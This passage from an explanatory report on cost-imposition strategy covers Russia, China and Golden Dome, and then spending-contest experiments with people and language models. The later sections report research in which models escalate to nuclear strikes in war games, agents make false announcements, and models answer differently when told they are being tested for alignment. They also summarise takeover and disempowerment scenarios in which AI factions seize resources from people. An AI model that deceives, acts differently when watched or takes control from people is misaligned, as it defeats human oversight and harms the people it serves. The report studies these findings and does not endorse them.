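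### How Russia used the study

Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. That April, RAND added a note to the summary's web page saying that Russian state media had mischaracterized the research, and pointed readers to RAND's work on Russian propaganda. In RAND's *Beyond the Headlines*, the researcher Christopher Paul describes a "firehose of falsehood", a high volume of messages spread through television, proxy news sites and paid internet trolls.

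The summary is easy to quote selectively. It describes lethal aid to Ukraine as a way to "exploit Russia's greatest point of external vulnerability", but the next sentence warns against provoking a much wider war. The full report states that its purpose was to evaluate options, not to propose a policy. Still, the Army had paid for a list of ways to unbalance Russia, and Russian officials could see that as hostile without misrepresenting it.

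Critics outside Russia also saw the study as a sign of American policy. Factum's *Overextending and Unbalancing Russia*, a commentary from Sri Lanka, argues that Washington tends to adopt RAND's recommendations. Three of the study's researchers presented it in an American defence speaker series in September 2019, according to NSI's *Extending Russia* (2019). But the presentation doesn't show that officials adopted the study's recommendations, and the United States had begun sending Ukraine anti-tank missiles in 2018, before the study came out.

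In December 2023 Russia's Justice Ministry declared RAND an "undesirable" organization, which bars it from operating in the country. The Moscow Times (2023) reported that the ministry gave no explanation. By then RAND had published a great deal about the Russian military's performance in Ukraine, so the decision may have been unrelated to the 2019 study.

### Russian military spending since 2022

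Dobbins and colleagues wrote that Russia's military budget had levelled off and was due to decline gradually, but the war in Ukraine sent it sharply upwards. Russia's federal government spent about 3.6 trillion roubles on national defence in 2021. It planned to spend 13.5 trillion in 2025, more than twice as much even after inflation, and 12.9 trillion in 2026. As a share of national output, defence spending rose from under 3 percent in 2021 to a little over 6 percent in 2025, with about 5.5 percent planned for 2026. These figures understate the burden because they leave out items such as the bonuses that regional governments pay to recruits.

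None of this tests the study's ratings, because the study covered peacetime measures short of violence, whereas Russia chose to invade and spent most of the money on fighting a war. The earlier forecast was not careless, since it described the plans of a government that had not yet decided on a full-scale war.

Russia's military budget more than doubled in real terms despite the far broader sanctions that Western governments imposed after the invasion, whereas the study had expected pressure on Russia's income to limit that budget. Russia might have spent even more without sanctions. But a government that considers a war vital can protect its military budget for years by borrowing, raising taxes and cutting other spending. Russia raised its value-added tax from 20 to 22 percent in January 2026, partly to pay for defence. Its military burden is still well below American estimates of the Soviet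 burden in the 1980s.

CNAS (2026), an American think tank, observes that the war has also tied down Russian troops and equipment on the country's western flank and limited what Moscow can do elsewhere. If Russia comes out of the war with a weakened Ukraine and a more compliant government in Kyiv, CNAS expects Moscow to be able to use some of those forces in other places.

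## The United States and China since 2012

Several years before RAND published its options for straining Russia, American planners revived the idea of cost imposition with China in mind. Ekman, a former Pentagon analyst of fighter aircraft, recalls a budget review in which one of two fighter programmes was plainly the better value. A colleague defended the other because it would "impose costs" on an adversary. Ekman had no answer and admits that he didn't understand the argument, and he came to think that many people who used the phrase didn't understand it either.

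The circumstances resembled those of forty years earlier, when Marshall wrote. The United States was leaving long wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, as it had left Vietnam, and a rival had used the time to modernize its forces. Congress was also cutting military spending, which made a strategy that promised more advantage for less money appealing. In 2012 the Obama administration announced that it would shift its attention towards Asia, and Mahnken and his co-authors urged a cost-imposing strategy against China. Krepinevich and his co-authors found no sign that the government had one. Congressman Randy Forbes proposed ordering the Pentagon to study the subject.

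### A richer and less burdened rival

China was much harder to exhaust than the Soviet Union had been. The table compares the two, using Ekman's figures for China and the uncertain American estimates of Soviet spending that were current in the 1980s.

| | Soviet Union, 1980s | China, 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Military spending compared with the United States | About 50% more | About 70% less |
| Share of national output | 15–17% | About 2% |
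| Real growth in military spending | About 2% a year | About 11% a year over two decades |

China spent about $180 billion on its military in 2012. Spending 15 percent of its output would have required about $1.35 trillion, more than twice the American defence budget of $646 billion. Even at an exchange ratio of two, with each additional American dollar forcing China to spend two, the United States would have had to spend nearly $600 billion more a year, almost doubling its own budget. That ratio would have been better than in most of the historical cases. China's growth would soon have absorbed smaller burdens. Its military spending was rising by 11 percent, or about $20 billion, a year, so an imposed cost of $20 billion would have used up a single year's increase.

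The American advantage in money was also smaller than the gap between the two countries' total budgets, because the United States has commitments all over the world. Ekman cites an estimate that 35 percent of the US defence budget, or $226 billion, paid for forces it could use in a conflict with China. On that basis, the two countries were close to parity in East Asia.

Because the two economies depended on each other through trade, serious damage to China's would have hurt the United States too. Ekman also worried that a heavier military burden could cause popular discontent, which the Chinese government might ignore or turn towards conflict with the United States or its partners. He preferred choices that would make China shift money within a fixed share of its national output. James Steinberg and Michael O'Hanlon, two American foreign policy scholars, had proposed that the United States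 and China agree to a spending ratio of two to one. Ekman thought that cost imposition would work better under such a limit, because it would in effect fix China's budget, as in Schelling's missile example. In 2012, however, China could have added more than $140 billion a year before reaching that limit. He concluded that the strategy would "probably not bankrupt China".

### Missiles against air defences

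Ekman tested the idea on three contests between American and Chinese air power, and in one of them China was imposing costs on the United States. By the end of 2012 China had more than 1,100 short-range ballistic missiles facing Taiwan. Ekman cites a RAND estimate that 60 to 200 of them could put most of the island's fighter bases out of action. Longer-range missiles could reach American bases in Okinawa and Guam.

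Defending those bases is expensive. In 2014 a battery of THAAD, an American system that shoots down ballistic missiles late in their flight, cost about $800 million and protected only a small area. Some interceptors have since become more expensive. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair 2026), a study for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, reports that the SM-3 Block IIA interceptor cost about $27 million before fiscal year 2025 and will cost nearly $30 million in 2027.

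In September 2013 General Herbert Carlisle, who commanded American air forces in the Pacific, said they were "losing the cost imposition fight" with China in missile defence and in command and control. He may well have been right about the balance of costs, but China had good military reasons to build the missiles no matter how much the Americans spent in response. Ekman says only that the contest "may amount to" a Chinese competitive strategy.

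The United States also never bought enough batteries to protect everything within range, which Ekman thought it couldn't afford. Much of its loss was therefore in military capability rather than money. Its fighters might have to fly from distant bases with tanker support, or risk destruction on the ground. An exchange ratio that counted only purchases of air defences would leave out this loss.

Ekman recommended cheaper answers, such as hardened shelters, spare runways, repair equipment and more places for aircraft to operate. Hardening might even make some Chinese munitions obsolete. But China could respond with more missiles or more accurate ones, and few other airfields in the region had the runways, fuel and munitions that American fighters needed.

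### Strike aircraft and fighters

The contest between Chinese surface-to-air missiles and American strike aircraft looks better for the United States, at least in retrospect. From the mid-1990s China built up about 50 batteries of the Russian S-300 type and 60 less capable ones. According to one source, an S-300 battery cost $115 million, plus $1 million for each missile, so the 50 batteries would have cost nearly $6 billion without missiles. Over the same period the United States spent little on strike aircraft specifically to use against China. Its 156 bombers had other missions and mostly dated from the Cold War.

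Ekman suggests that China's purchase of modern air defences may count as a success for cost imposition, since the batteries pose no direct threat to the United States. But they can keep most American bombers and fighters farther from the Chinese coast, which would matter a great deal in a war over Taiwan. Nobody seems to have planned the result, and China might have bought the defences anyway.

New bombers are now unlikely to cost China more to defend against than they cost the United States to buy. Ekman put the cost of 80 to 100 new long-range bombers, which became the B-21 programme, at more than $100 billion. To spend that much in reply, China would have to buy the equivalent of about 870 more S-300 air-defence batteries. The bombers may still be worth having for other reasons.

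China also did not respond to some threats. American submarines could operate freely in Chinese coastal waters, yet Ekman found no major Chinese investment in hunting them. The United States had a large advantage in this area, as it had against the Soviet Union, but it couldn't use that advantage to impose costs on China because China didn't try to compete.

Ekman judged that the United States was winning the third contest, between the two countries' fighter aircraft. From 1995 to 2010, China retired 3,500 aircraft and bought at least 649 new or modernized fighters. The US Air Force retired about 970 aircraft and bought 266. China still trailed by 15 to 20 years in technology and was especially weak in jet engines. After Russia stopped selling China military aircraft in 2006, China also had to pay more of the cost of developing its own.

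These numbers don't show that China paid more, because Ekman gives no total price for either side's purchases. The American total included 184 F-22s, which were much more expensive than most Chinese fighters, and many of the aircraft China retired were so old that it would have retired them anyway. China also got a lot for its money. By Ekman's own account, its air force advanced the equivalent of forty years in fifteen. Unlike air defence batteries, the new fighters could also threaten American forces and their allies. China's stealthy J-20, a prototype when Ekman wrote, entered service in 2017. Meanwhile, the United States was buying the F-35, a programme with a total acquisition cost of nearly $400 billion.

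The three contests also overlap. China can use ballistic missiles to destroy American fighters on the ground, so it doesn't have to match them in the air. When Ekman added the missiles to China's costs, and base defences and tankers to America's, the comparison became even less favourable to the United States.

### Dispersal, decoys and Chinese perceptions

The Air Force is still working on questions Marshall would have recognized. Air University's *Cost Imposition in Strategic Competition and PRC Views of U.S. Systems*, a list of research topics from Air Force headquarters and the service's China institute, asks which American weapons worry the Chinese military, how those worries affect what it buys, and how far the Air Force's Cold War investments imposed costs on China. Officers need the answers to predict how China will respond, and this basic research was still unfinished more than a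 decade after Ekman's paper.

Air University lists two officers' theses from 2026 that recommend cheaper equipment. Major Harry Baumeister wants the Space Force to replace a few expensive satellites with many cheap ones, so that attacking the network would cost an enemy more than it gained. Commander Andrea Bellavia proposes dispersing naval forces and using inexpensive decoy ships and drones that imitate an aircraft carrier's emissions, so that China would waste expensive long-range missiles, such as the DF-26, on false targets.

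Both ideas could make American forces harder to defeat, but neither is mainly a way of raising China's peacetime spending. Baumeister's satellites would give China a reason not to attack, which is closer to deterrence. Most of the waste in Bellavia's plan would occur during a war. In peacetime, the decoys would impose a cost only if they led China to buy more missiles or better sensors, and more Chinese missiles would also increase the danger to the United States.

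### Golden Dome

The largest current test of these ideas is Golden Dome, a planned missile defence of the United States. President Donald Trump ordered it in January 2025 to protect against attacks by "peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries". The order called for interceptors in orbit that would hit missiles while their engines were still burning, which was also a central aim of SDI.

Estimates of Golden Dome's cost differ widely. Trump said in May 2025 that it would cost $175 billion, according to NPR's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026). In March 2026 General Michael Guetlein, the Space Force officer in charge of it, put the cost at $185 billion over ten years. In May the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which analyses costs for Congress, estimated that a system broadly meeting Trump's order would cost about $1.2 trillion over twenty years. That is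 about $60 billion a year, more than three times Guetlein's annual average, so the longer period explains only part of the gap.

CBO priced a system of its own design because the Pentagon hadn't published its plans. Guetlein says outside analysts' figures are far too high because they multiply the cost of older systems. But the Pentagon has refused CBO's requests for briefings, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). CBO suggested that the Pentagon might be planning a smaller system, paying for parts of it from other budgets, or both.

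American officials mainly justify Golden Dome as protection. Supporters of cost imposition could add that it will force Russia and China to spend money to keep their missiles effective. CBO gives this argument some support. According to CBO passages quoted in TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*, both countries could overwhelm CBO's notional system with their current nuclear forces but might still add missiles to be sure of keeping that ability.

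The argument is probably strongest for small attacks with non-nuclear missiles. Tom Karako, an American missile defence analyst, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that a conventional strike on the United States could have a strategic effect without necessarily provoking nuclear retaliation, and that Golden Dome is partly meant to defeat such a strike. An attacker that had planned to send five missiles would need to send more to get any through.

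Golden Dome would tend to push rivals to spend on weapons that can attack the United States, because a missile defence gives them a reason to buy more or better missiles. American bombers, by contrast, gave the Soviet Union a reason to buy air defences, which couldn't attack the United States.

### The price of ten more missiles

The defender's costs are high because satellites in low orbit can't stay above a missile field. CBO's design needs 7,800 orbiting interceptors to keep about 20 within reach of the launch site at all times, enough for two shots at each of ten missiles. At $22 million each, the first set would cost about $172 billion. The satellites last only about five years, so the United States would need to replace nearly 1,600 a year, at an annual cost of about $35 billion.

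A rival could restore its original position by adding ten missiles to the salvo. Russia and China don't publish the prices of their intercontinental missiles, so the first row of the table uses the $74 million that SpaceX charges for a dedicated Falcon 9 launch. The Falcon 9 is partly reusable and much larger than most intercontinental missiles. The second row uses a deliberately high figure of $1 billion, to allow for warheads, silos and crews. The last column replaces CBO's price for a satellite with $1.3 million, the lowest price that Stein and colleagues consider. They took that price from plans for SDI and think it unlikely.

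| Price of each extra missile | Exchange ratio, satellites at $22 million | Exchange ratio, satellites at $1.3 million |
|---|---|---|
| $74 million | 0.004 | 0.07 |
| $1 billion | 0.06 | 1.0 |

With CBO's prices, the ratio would reach one only if each missile cost about $17 billion. The table also understates the American cost by leaving out replacement satellites. Over twenty years the orbiting layer would cost $743 billion, more than four times as much as the first set of satellites. Since Russia and China could already overwhelm a defence of this size, they wouldn't need to buy even the ten extra missiles.

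A rival can also make each missile harder to intercept by shortening its burn time. An interceptor's reach is roughly its speed multiplied by the time it has, which is the missile's burn time minus the time the defence takes to detect the launch and react. Suppose the interceptor flies at 4 kilometres per second and the defence takes 30 seconds to detect the launch and react. The interceptor can reach a target 640 kilometres away if the missile burns for 190 seconds, but only 280 kilometres away if it burns for 100 seconds. With the shorter burn, each satellite covers less than a fifth of the area, so the defence needs about five times as many. The physicist Richard Garwin estimated in 1990 that a missile with a 100-second burn would be only 5 percent heavier.

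Decoys could be cheaper still. Stein and colleagues suggest that China might regularly launch research rockets with boosters that look like those of its DF-31 missile to use up interceptors. Anti-satellite weapons could destroy the interceptors directly. A 1990 study at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory, estimated that small ground-launched weapons would have a cost advantage of about 40 to 1 over undefended interceptors in orbit. The anti-satellite weapons that Russia and China have tested probably cost much more than the ones in that study.

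One of Stein and colleagues' calculations is more favourable to the defence. Russia's Sarmat is a large liquid-fuelled missile that probably burns for about four minutes, and they estimate that a constellation aimed at it could cost as little as $4 billion. The largest planned field has 34 silos, so the constellation would cost about $118 million per missile, which may not be far from the cost of a Sarmat. They put upkeep at $115 million a year, but this looks low, since replacing a fifth of the satellites annually would cost closer to $800 million. The $4 billion estimate also uses the $1.3 million satellite and allows interception up to 100 seconds after the engines stop, when most of the warheads would already be on their way and would still arrive.

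### What Russia and China have done

In a joint statement in May 2025, Russia and China called the programme deeply destabilizing. According to Stein and colleagues, Chinese diplomats and military specialists had said years earlier that they would copy the Soviet asymmetric response to SDI, which they called the "Andropov solution".

Much of what Russia and China have built fits that approach. Russia has deployed lasers that can dazzle satellites, and in 2017 it tested a missile whose warheads each have their own small propulsion unit, so that one hit after separation can't destroy them all. In May 2026 it successfully tested the Sarmat missile for the second time. Vladimir Putin has suggested the Sarmat could fly over the South Pole to avoid American defences. China has built 320 missile silos in three fields since about 2020. In September 2025 it paraded a new missile, the DF-61, which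 some analysts believe also gives each warhead its own propulsion.

Hardly any of this can be a reaction to Golden Dome. Most of the programmes were under way before Trump's order, and China could not have developed the DF-61 in the eight months between the order and the parade. Russia and China may have been responding to American missile defences in general, or wanted larger and more reliable forces for other reasons. Later writers could easily credit or blame Golden Dome for weapons that already existed, as with the Soviet projects of 1985.

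Golden Dome has also become less ambitious. In September 2026 Guetlein said it would prioritise stopping attacks by "rogue" states and surprise strikes on American leaders. The Pentagon plans to connect existing defences by 2028 and add newer technology, including directed energy, by 2035. Twelve companies are competing to design the orbiting interceptors, and flight tests should start in 2027. This narrower plan would give Russia and China less reason to respond than the shield Trump ordered.

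So far the uncertain budget is the American one. Guetlein has said that the United States can't protect itself and go bankrupt at the same time (Defense Daily, *Guetlein On Golden Dome*). In August 2026 he warned that there would be no Golden Dome unless Congress made its funding a priority (Novelly, 2026, *‘There is no Golden Dome’ unless Congress prioritizes funding, general warns*). Senate appropriators nonetheless made deep cuts to the administration's $17 billion request in a draft bill that November (Lawrence, 2026, *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*). The programme's deputy director said it was continuing on money from the previous year (DefenseScoop, 2026, *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues*). Planners in Moscow and Beijing can therefore wait to see what Congress funds before deciding whether to spend money on a response,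 much as Soviet planners did with SDI.

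## Experiments with people and language models in spending contests

Historians can rarely tell what a government would have spent if its rival had done nothing. In an experiment, researchers can set the prize, the costs and the rules, repeat the contest many times, and compare players' spending with the predictions of theory. Economists have run such contests with people for decades. More recently, researchers have put language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in charge of simulated countries and had them play auctions and other spending games.

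### The dollar auction

Shubik (1971), in *The Dollar Auction game*, described an auction for a dollar bill in which the highest bidder gets the dollar but the second-highest bidder has to pay too. *Martin Shubik's Dollar Auction Game* (2011), a post on the economics blog Conversable Economist, explains why bidders keep raising their bids. Suppose A has bid 95 cents and B has bid $1. If A quits, A loses 95 cents, but if A bids $1.05 and wins, A loses only 5 cents. B then faces the same choice, so the bidding can go well past a dollar.

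A bidder can fall into this trap without being swayed by sunk costs. If B is likely to stop, it makes sense for A to bid another 10 cents for a chance at a whole dollar, but B can reason the same way. Shubik recommended playing the game with a large crowd "during a party when spirits are high", because people were then less likely to calculate before the first two bids.

Careful bidders should do better. Ødegaard and Zheng (2017), in *Multilateral Deescalation in the Dollar Auction*, studied the game's equilibria, in which no bidder can gain by changing strategy alone. Contrary to Shubik's conjecture, they found that bidders may together pay as much as the prize is worth on average, but not more. Arms races seldom have a fixed end, and *Bubbles are rational* (2013) concludes that rational bidders can escalate only in auctions that also lack one.

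Bidders in a dollar auction overspend, but they are not pursuing a cost-imposing strategy. Their money goes to the auctioneer, so neither gains from the other's losses, and each would prefer that the other stop bidding immediately.

### Contests in the laboratory

In 1989 the economists Millner and Pratt paired people up to compete for $8. Both players paid what they bid, and each one's chance of winning was their share of the total spending, as in the contest formula for arms races. In theory each should have spent $2, but on average they spent significantly more.

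In *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, Sheremeta (2013) reviewed 30 such experiments. Players spent significantly more than predicted in 28 of them, by between 10 and 256 percent. The median excess was 72 percent. With that excess, the two players in Millner and Pratt's contest would together spend $6.88, still less than the prize.

Players are more likely to spend more than the prize is worth in contests with many players. The table uses results that Sheremeta cites from Lim and colleagues, converted into shares of the prize.

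| Players | Predicted total spending | Excess over prediction | Actual total spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% of the prize | 30% | 65% of the prize |
| 4 | 75% | 61% | 121% |
| 9 | 89% | 230% | 293% |

The naval race and the Cold War each had two main sides, so the first row is the closest match. People also overspend in all-pay auctions, where everyone pays their bid and the highest bidder always wins, though they don't always overspend when there are only two bidders.

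Larger budgets also raise spending. In one of Sheremeta's experiments, four people competed for a prize of 120, and theory predicted that each would spend 22.5. People with a budget of 60 spent 29.3 on average, while those with a budget of 40 spent 21.0. In theory, the budget should have made no difference, since both were well above 22.5. One explanation is that people make mistakes, and a bigger budget allows bigger ones. People may also be more willing to spend when they have more money, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

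Some people compete because they like winning. When Sheremeta offered a prize of zero, more than 40 percent of participants still paid to compete for it. *Experimental Research on Contests* (Sheremeta, 2018) also attributes high bids to impulsiveness and a concern for doing better than others. The latter motive is the closest to cost imposition, because a player who wants to finish ahead gains when a rival wastes money. But the review offers it as a reason for bidding high, and high bids are a clumsy way to make a rival overspend.

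Arms competition is an especially clumsy way for a stronger player to exhaust a rival, because laboratory results support the discouragement effect, which means a weaker rival is likely to cut back. In a war of attrition, where both sides pay to stay in until one quits, the side with the advantage usually wins. Groups overspend even more than individuals do. Sheremeta's review suggests that people may combine loyalty to their own group with hostility towards the other, which could also apply to countries.

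The stakes in these experiments are small, and the players often bid with money the researchers gave them. Nobody can be ruined, and a losing player can't attack the other. The results are therefore better evidence that people misjudge a contest than that they would spend until they had nothing left.

### Simulated countries that kept arming

In January 2024, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues published an influential early test of language models, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. They simulated eight nations named after colours, with a single model running all eight in each simulation. They used GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training. The simulations started from a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack and lasted 14 turns, each representing a day. They ran each combination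 of model and starting situation ten times.

Each turn, a nation chose from 27 kinds of action, including trade deals, arms buildups, disarmament and nuclear strikes. Military capacity rose for every model in every scenario, although nations could always disarm and doing so improved their political stability and influence abroad.

The nations seem to have armed for security. After reading the models' stated reasoning, Rivera and colleagues speculated that the models equated military spending with power and safety. In one example, GPT-3.5, playing Red, launched a full nuclear attack on Purple because Purple had acquired nuclear weapons. This resembles preventive war, and the quoted reasoning contains nothing about draining Purple's budget. Nations also couldn't choose how much to spend on a buildup, because each buildup added one fixed unit of military capacity. The simulation can therefore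 show a tendency to arm, but not how much a model would give up to keep arming.

In some settings, newer models don't choose weapons. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 expert-written scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. When asked whether a country should pursue nuclear weapons, the models advised against it at least 99 percent of the time.

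The models were less willing to limit weapons by agreement. Depending on the model, they declined to cooperate with arms control in about 41 to 72 percent of answers. Some of these refusals may come from the format, which allowed only "cooperate" or "do not cooperate". In a small follow-up, the researchers let the models reject both options. The models did so in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed cooperation with conditions. The benchmark asks for advice on a single decision, so a model has no chance to wear a rival down.

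### Models that would not back down

A strategy of exhaustion works only if the rival keeps responding. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) found something like this persistence in 21 simulated nuclear crises between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models chose from 30 options that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Over 329 turns, no model accommodated its opponent or withdrew. Under pressure, the most they did was reduce the level of violence, and threats more often led the other side to escalate than to comply.

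Payne's models tried to coerce or defeat each other through threats and force, not by buying weapons. A model that won't give in during a crisis might still stop paying for an arms race that was losing it money. Deadlines also changed the results. Claude Sonnet 4 won all its games against other models when there was no deadline but only a third when there was one, while GPT-5.2 went from winning none to three-quarters.

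A rival can also attack before the costs build up. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini play a game in which each side chose each period whether to attack or do nothing. Attacking a peaceful opponent brought the best result, but peace was better for both than mutual attack. War broke out in 65 percent of the basic games, usually in the first period. It broke out in 81 percent of games with three players, 100 percent of games in which the players knew there would be ten periods, and 42.5 percent of games in which they could exchange messages.

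Neither side could arm in Chupilkin's game, so the attacks were not a response to the cost of an arms race. But they suggest that if striking first gives an advantage, a contest between language models may be short, as one between states can be in Fearon's model of arming.

### Do language models overspend?

The most direct test would be to have models play the contests economists have given to people. Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, reviewed 15 studies comparing people and language models in strategic games and found none that used lottery contests or all-pay auctions. In the games those studies used, models were usually fairer, more cooperative or closer to the theoretical solution than people.

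Teo thinks this is because models' training data includes the textbook solutions to famous games. If so, a model playing Millner and Pratt's contest might bid close to $2 and overspend less than people do. Teo expects models to make mistakes in an unfamiliar contest too, but different kinds of mistakes from people's.

Some research suggests that models might also overspend less because past spending has little influence on them. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tested gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, for the tendency to continue with something because of what one has already put into it. The effect was zero in nine of twelve conditions and negligible in the rest. But a bidder who ignores past spending can still get caught in the dollar auction, because bidding another 10 cents may look worthwhile in its own right.

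Weaker models make expensive mistakes in auctions. In *Cattle Trade* (2026), a test in which models bid and bluff to collect sets of cards, the best players paid 600 to 750 coins for each set of four, while one weaker model paid 1,193. Another raised its own bid from 10 to 850 over 49 rounds in which nobody else was bidding, probably because it didn't detect the lack of competition. Three simple computer programs in the same game never overbid.

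The war of attrition in *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs* (2025) is closer to a test of exhaustion, because a player wins by outlasting the other. The prize is worth 5. The cost of staying in starts at 2 and halves each turn, so a player's total cost stays below 4. Both players lose if neither has quit by turn 30.

Many pairs settled early, but a notable share ended with both players surrendering, often near the limit. Pairs that reached that point had lost nearly 8 between them over a prize worth 5 that neither won. The software may have caused some of these double losses, because it made a player continue whenever its answer contained an error. Further training eliminated the double losses. The game can't test whether a model would keep spending until it was ruined, because each player's losses are capped below the value of the prize.

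#### Weapons that used up a shared resource

*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which players have a real choice between weapons and production. Twenty agents, all running on GPT-5-mini, built industry and military forces over up to 40 turns. A stronger agent could seize a neighbour's industry. Polluting industry used up a biosphere that all the agents shared, and so did any military forces beyond what an agent's green industry could offset. If the biosphere ran out, everyone lost. The researchers falsely told the agents that green industry could restore it.

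Almost all the agents died out in 39 of the 48 early runs in which they couldn't see their neighbours' holdings. When agents could see those holdings, attacks nearly tripled, but an average of 22.6 percent of the biosphere survived, up from 3.5 percent. In later runs with a larger biosphere, the share ending in extinction fell from 40 to 7 percent when agents could announce whom they planned to attack, although the average number of attacks rose from 303 to 334.

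None of this required an agent to try to exhaust a rival. Attackers took what they wanted by force, and the collapse of the biosphere hurt them as much as anyone. The agents did make false announcements, even when the researchers hadn't told them they could lie. A false threat could lead a neighbour to buy weapons it didn't need, imposing a cost on the neighbour at very little expense to the agent that lied. But Bhandary and colleagues identified lies by comparing what agents said with what they later did, which can't establish that an agent intended this effect.

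### Prompts and war stories

Small changes in what researchers tell a model can change the outcome. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), the instructions told agents bidding for shares of a prize to "establish a low-bid cooperation state to save money". The agents lowered their bids together over ten rounds, much as two rivals might agree to disarm.

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) used Mistral-7B, a small model, to repeat part of Rivera and colleagues' experiment. Asking the model to think about de-escalation before acting cut its average escalation score by 57 percent, and making its answers less random cut it by 48 percent. The score counts attacks and other hostile acts as well as arming, so it can't be used to measure how much the arms race slowed.

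Adding a single sentence to the prompt can have a similar effect on current models. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models how willing they were, from 0 to 100, to start a war to change another government's policy. The average answer was 20.7, but it fell to 7.3 when the prompt began with a statement that the model was being tested for alignment with human values.

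Chupilkin also varied the forecasts the models received, describing each factor only as "low" or "high". The table gives the effect of moving a factor from low to high, measured in standard deviations of the answers.

| Factor | Ordinary prompt | Prompt mentioning a test |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of success | 1.14 | 0.79 |
| Civilian victims | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Domestic support | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Military victims | 0.33 | 0.12 |
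| Economic cost | 0.29 | 0.08 |

Economic cost mattered least in both versions. A cost-imposing strategy meant to make a rival give up would work poorly against a decision-maker with these priorities, but one meant to make it overspend might work well. However, the models were deciding whether to start a war, not how much to spend on weapons, and cost may have had little effect on their decisions because it was described as "high" without a figure.

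Language models often give different answers to the same question. When Jensen and colleagues asked each model every question five times, all five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the questions about escalation. They also cite work on prompts in different languages. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), which is on this subject, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

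Models also learn about war from what people have written about it. Rivera and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, that models could be biased because scholars of international relations write more about how conflicts escalate than about how they calm down. Jensen and colleagues found that models drew on the real policies of the countries they were advising. When they advised China, a quarter of the answers in one sample mentioned the country's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. Payne based his two rival powers loosely on the Cold War, so a model that escalated may have been repeating Cold War history from its training data.

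## Could AI factions drive each other to total mobilization?

Language models in war games command imaginary armies and lose nothing when they waste money. AI systems that controlled industry would have real resources to lose. Suppose several AI factions, each a group of AI systems with shared aims, run their own factories, power stations, mines and computing centres. They want some of the same resources, such as energy and land. No government or court can enforce promises between them, and no faction is strong enough to subdue the others at once. Each might then keep building weapons to keep up with the others until it had nothing left to spend.

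No AI factions of this kind exist. AI systems can already plan, write software and carry out long tasks, but companies and governments own the hardware they run on and decide what the factories make. Hypothetical AI factions would also lack a limit that rulers faced in past arms races. Rulers needed their people to work, pay taxes and fight, and most of those people had other things they wanted to buy.

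### Research on rival AI systems

Much of the work on AI taking control considers one AI system facing humanity. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) examines when such a system would choose confrontation, but does not cover conflict among several systems. In *The Polarity Problem*, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask whether to expect one superintelligence (an AI system far more capable than people) or several.

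Whether AI factions would drive each other to total mobilization depends partly on whether the leader can get far ahead. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues that the checks between states and companies work only while no actor can vastly out-think and out-execute the others. A faction that improved itself much faster than its rivals could subdue them without a long race.

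AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is a fictional scenario in which two AI companies trail the leader by only a month. It varies an earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, in which the other companies trail by three to nine months. *Introducing AI 2027*, a summary on Astral Codex Ten by one of that scenario's authors, describes an arms race between the United States and China that leads both to pursue full automation over public objections, with AI running most of the economy by about 2029. These scenarios describe a possible route to AI-run industry, but they are fiction and can't show how likely it is.

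AI systems could also come to run industry without anyone seizing it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that firms and states that keep people in charge will lose out to those that hand decisions to AI. People would earn less, and AI systems could outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. According to *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), if an AI economy and a human one came into conflict over such resources, AI systems might ignore human property rights and set people's incomes at any level they chose, "potentially at zero". *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such gradual scenarios for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. A war or an energy shortage could interrupt that progress before AI systems controlled enough to form factions.

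*Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) argues that bargaining well is a separate skill that intelligence doesn't automatically bring, so even very capable AI systems might not avoid a wasteful arms race. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton gives three reasons why even perfectly rational AI systems might fight when doing so leaves them worse off. They may hide how strong or determined they are, be unable to make binding promises, or commit in advance to demands that turn out to be incompatible.

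A 2024 test called GovSim adds a little experimental evidence. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of what can go wrong when AI systems interact, describes how language models in the test shared a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even the most advanced of the 15 models kept the resource from collapsing only 54 percent of the time. The models had no weapons, and newer ones may do better, but the result resembles the game in which armed agents used up a shared biosphere.

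### How large a prize would exhaust both sides?

None of these works calculates how much rival factions would spend on arms, but the contest formula gives a rough answer. Two equal rivals competing for a prize worth V each spend V/4. If each can spend at most B, its whole spare output, both spend everything once V reaches 4B.

If one side's costs are k times the other's, each spends V × k/(1 + k)². Setting this equal to B gives the threshold for total mobilization:

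V = B × (1 + k)²/k

| Cost ratio | Prize at which both spend everything |
|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 4B |
| 2 to 1 | 4.5B |
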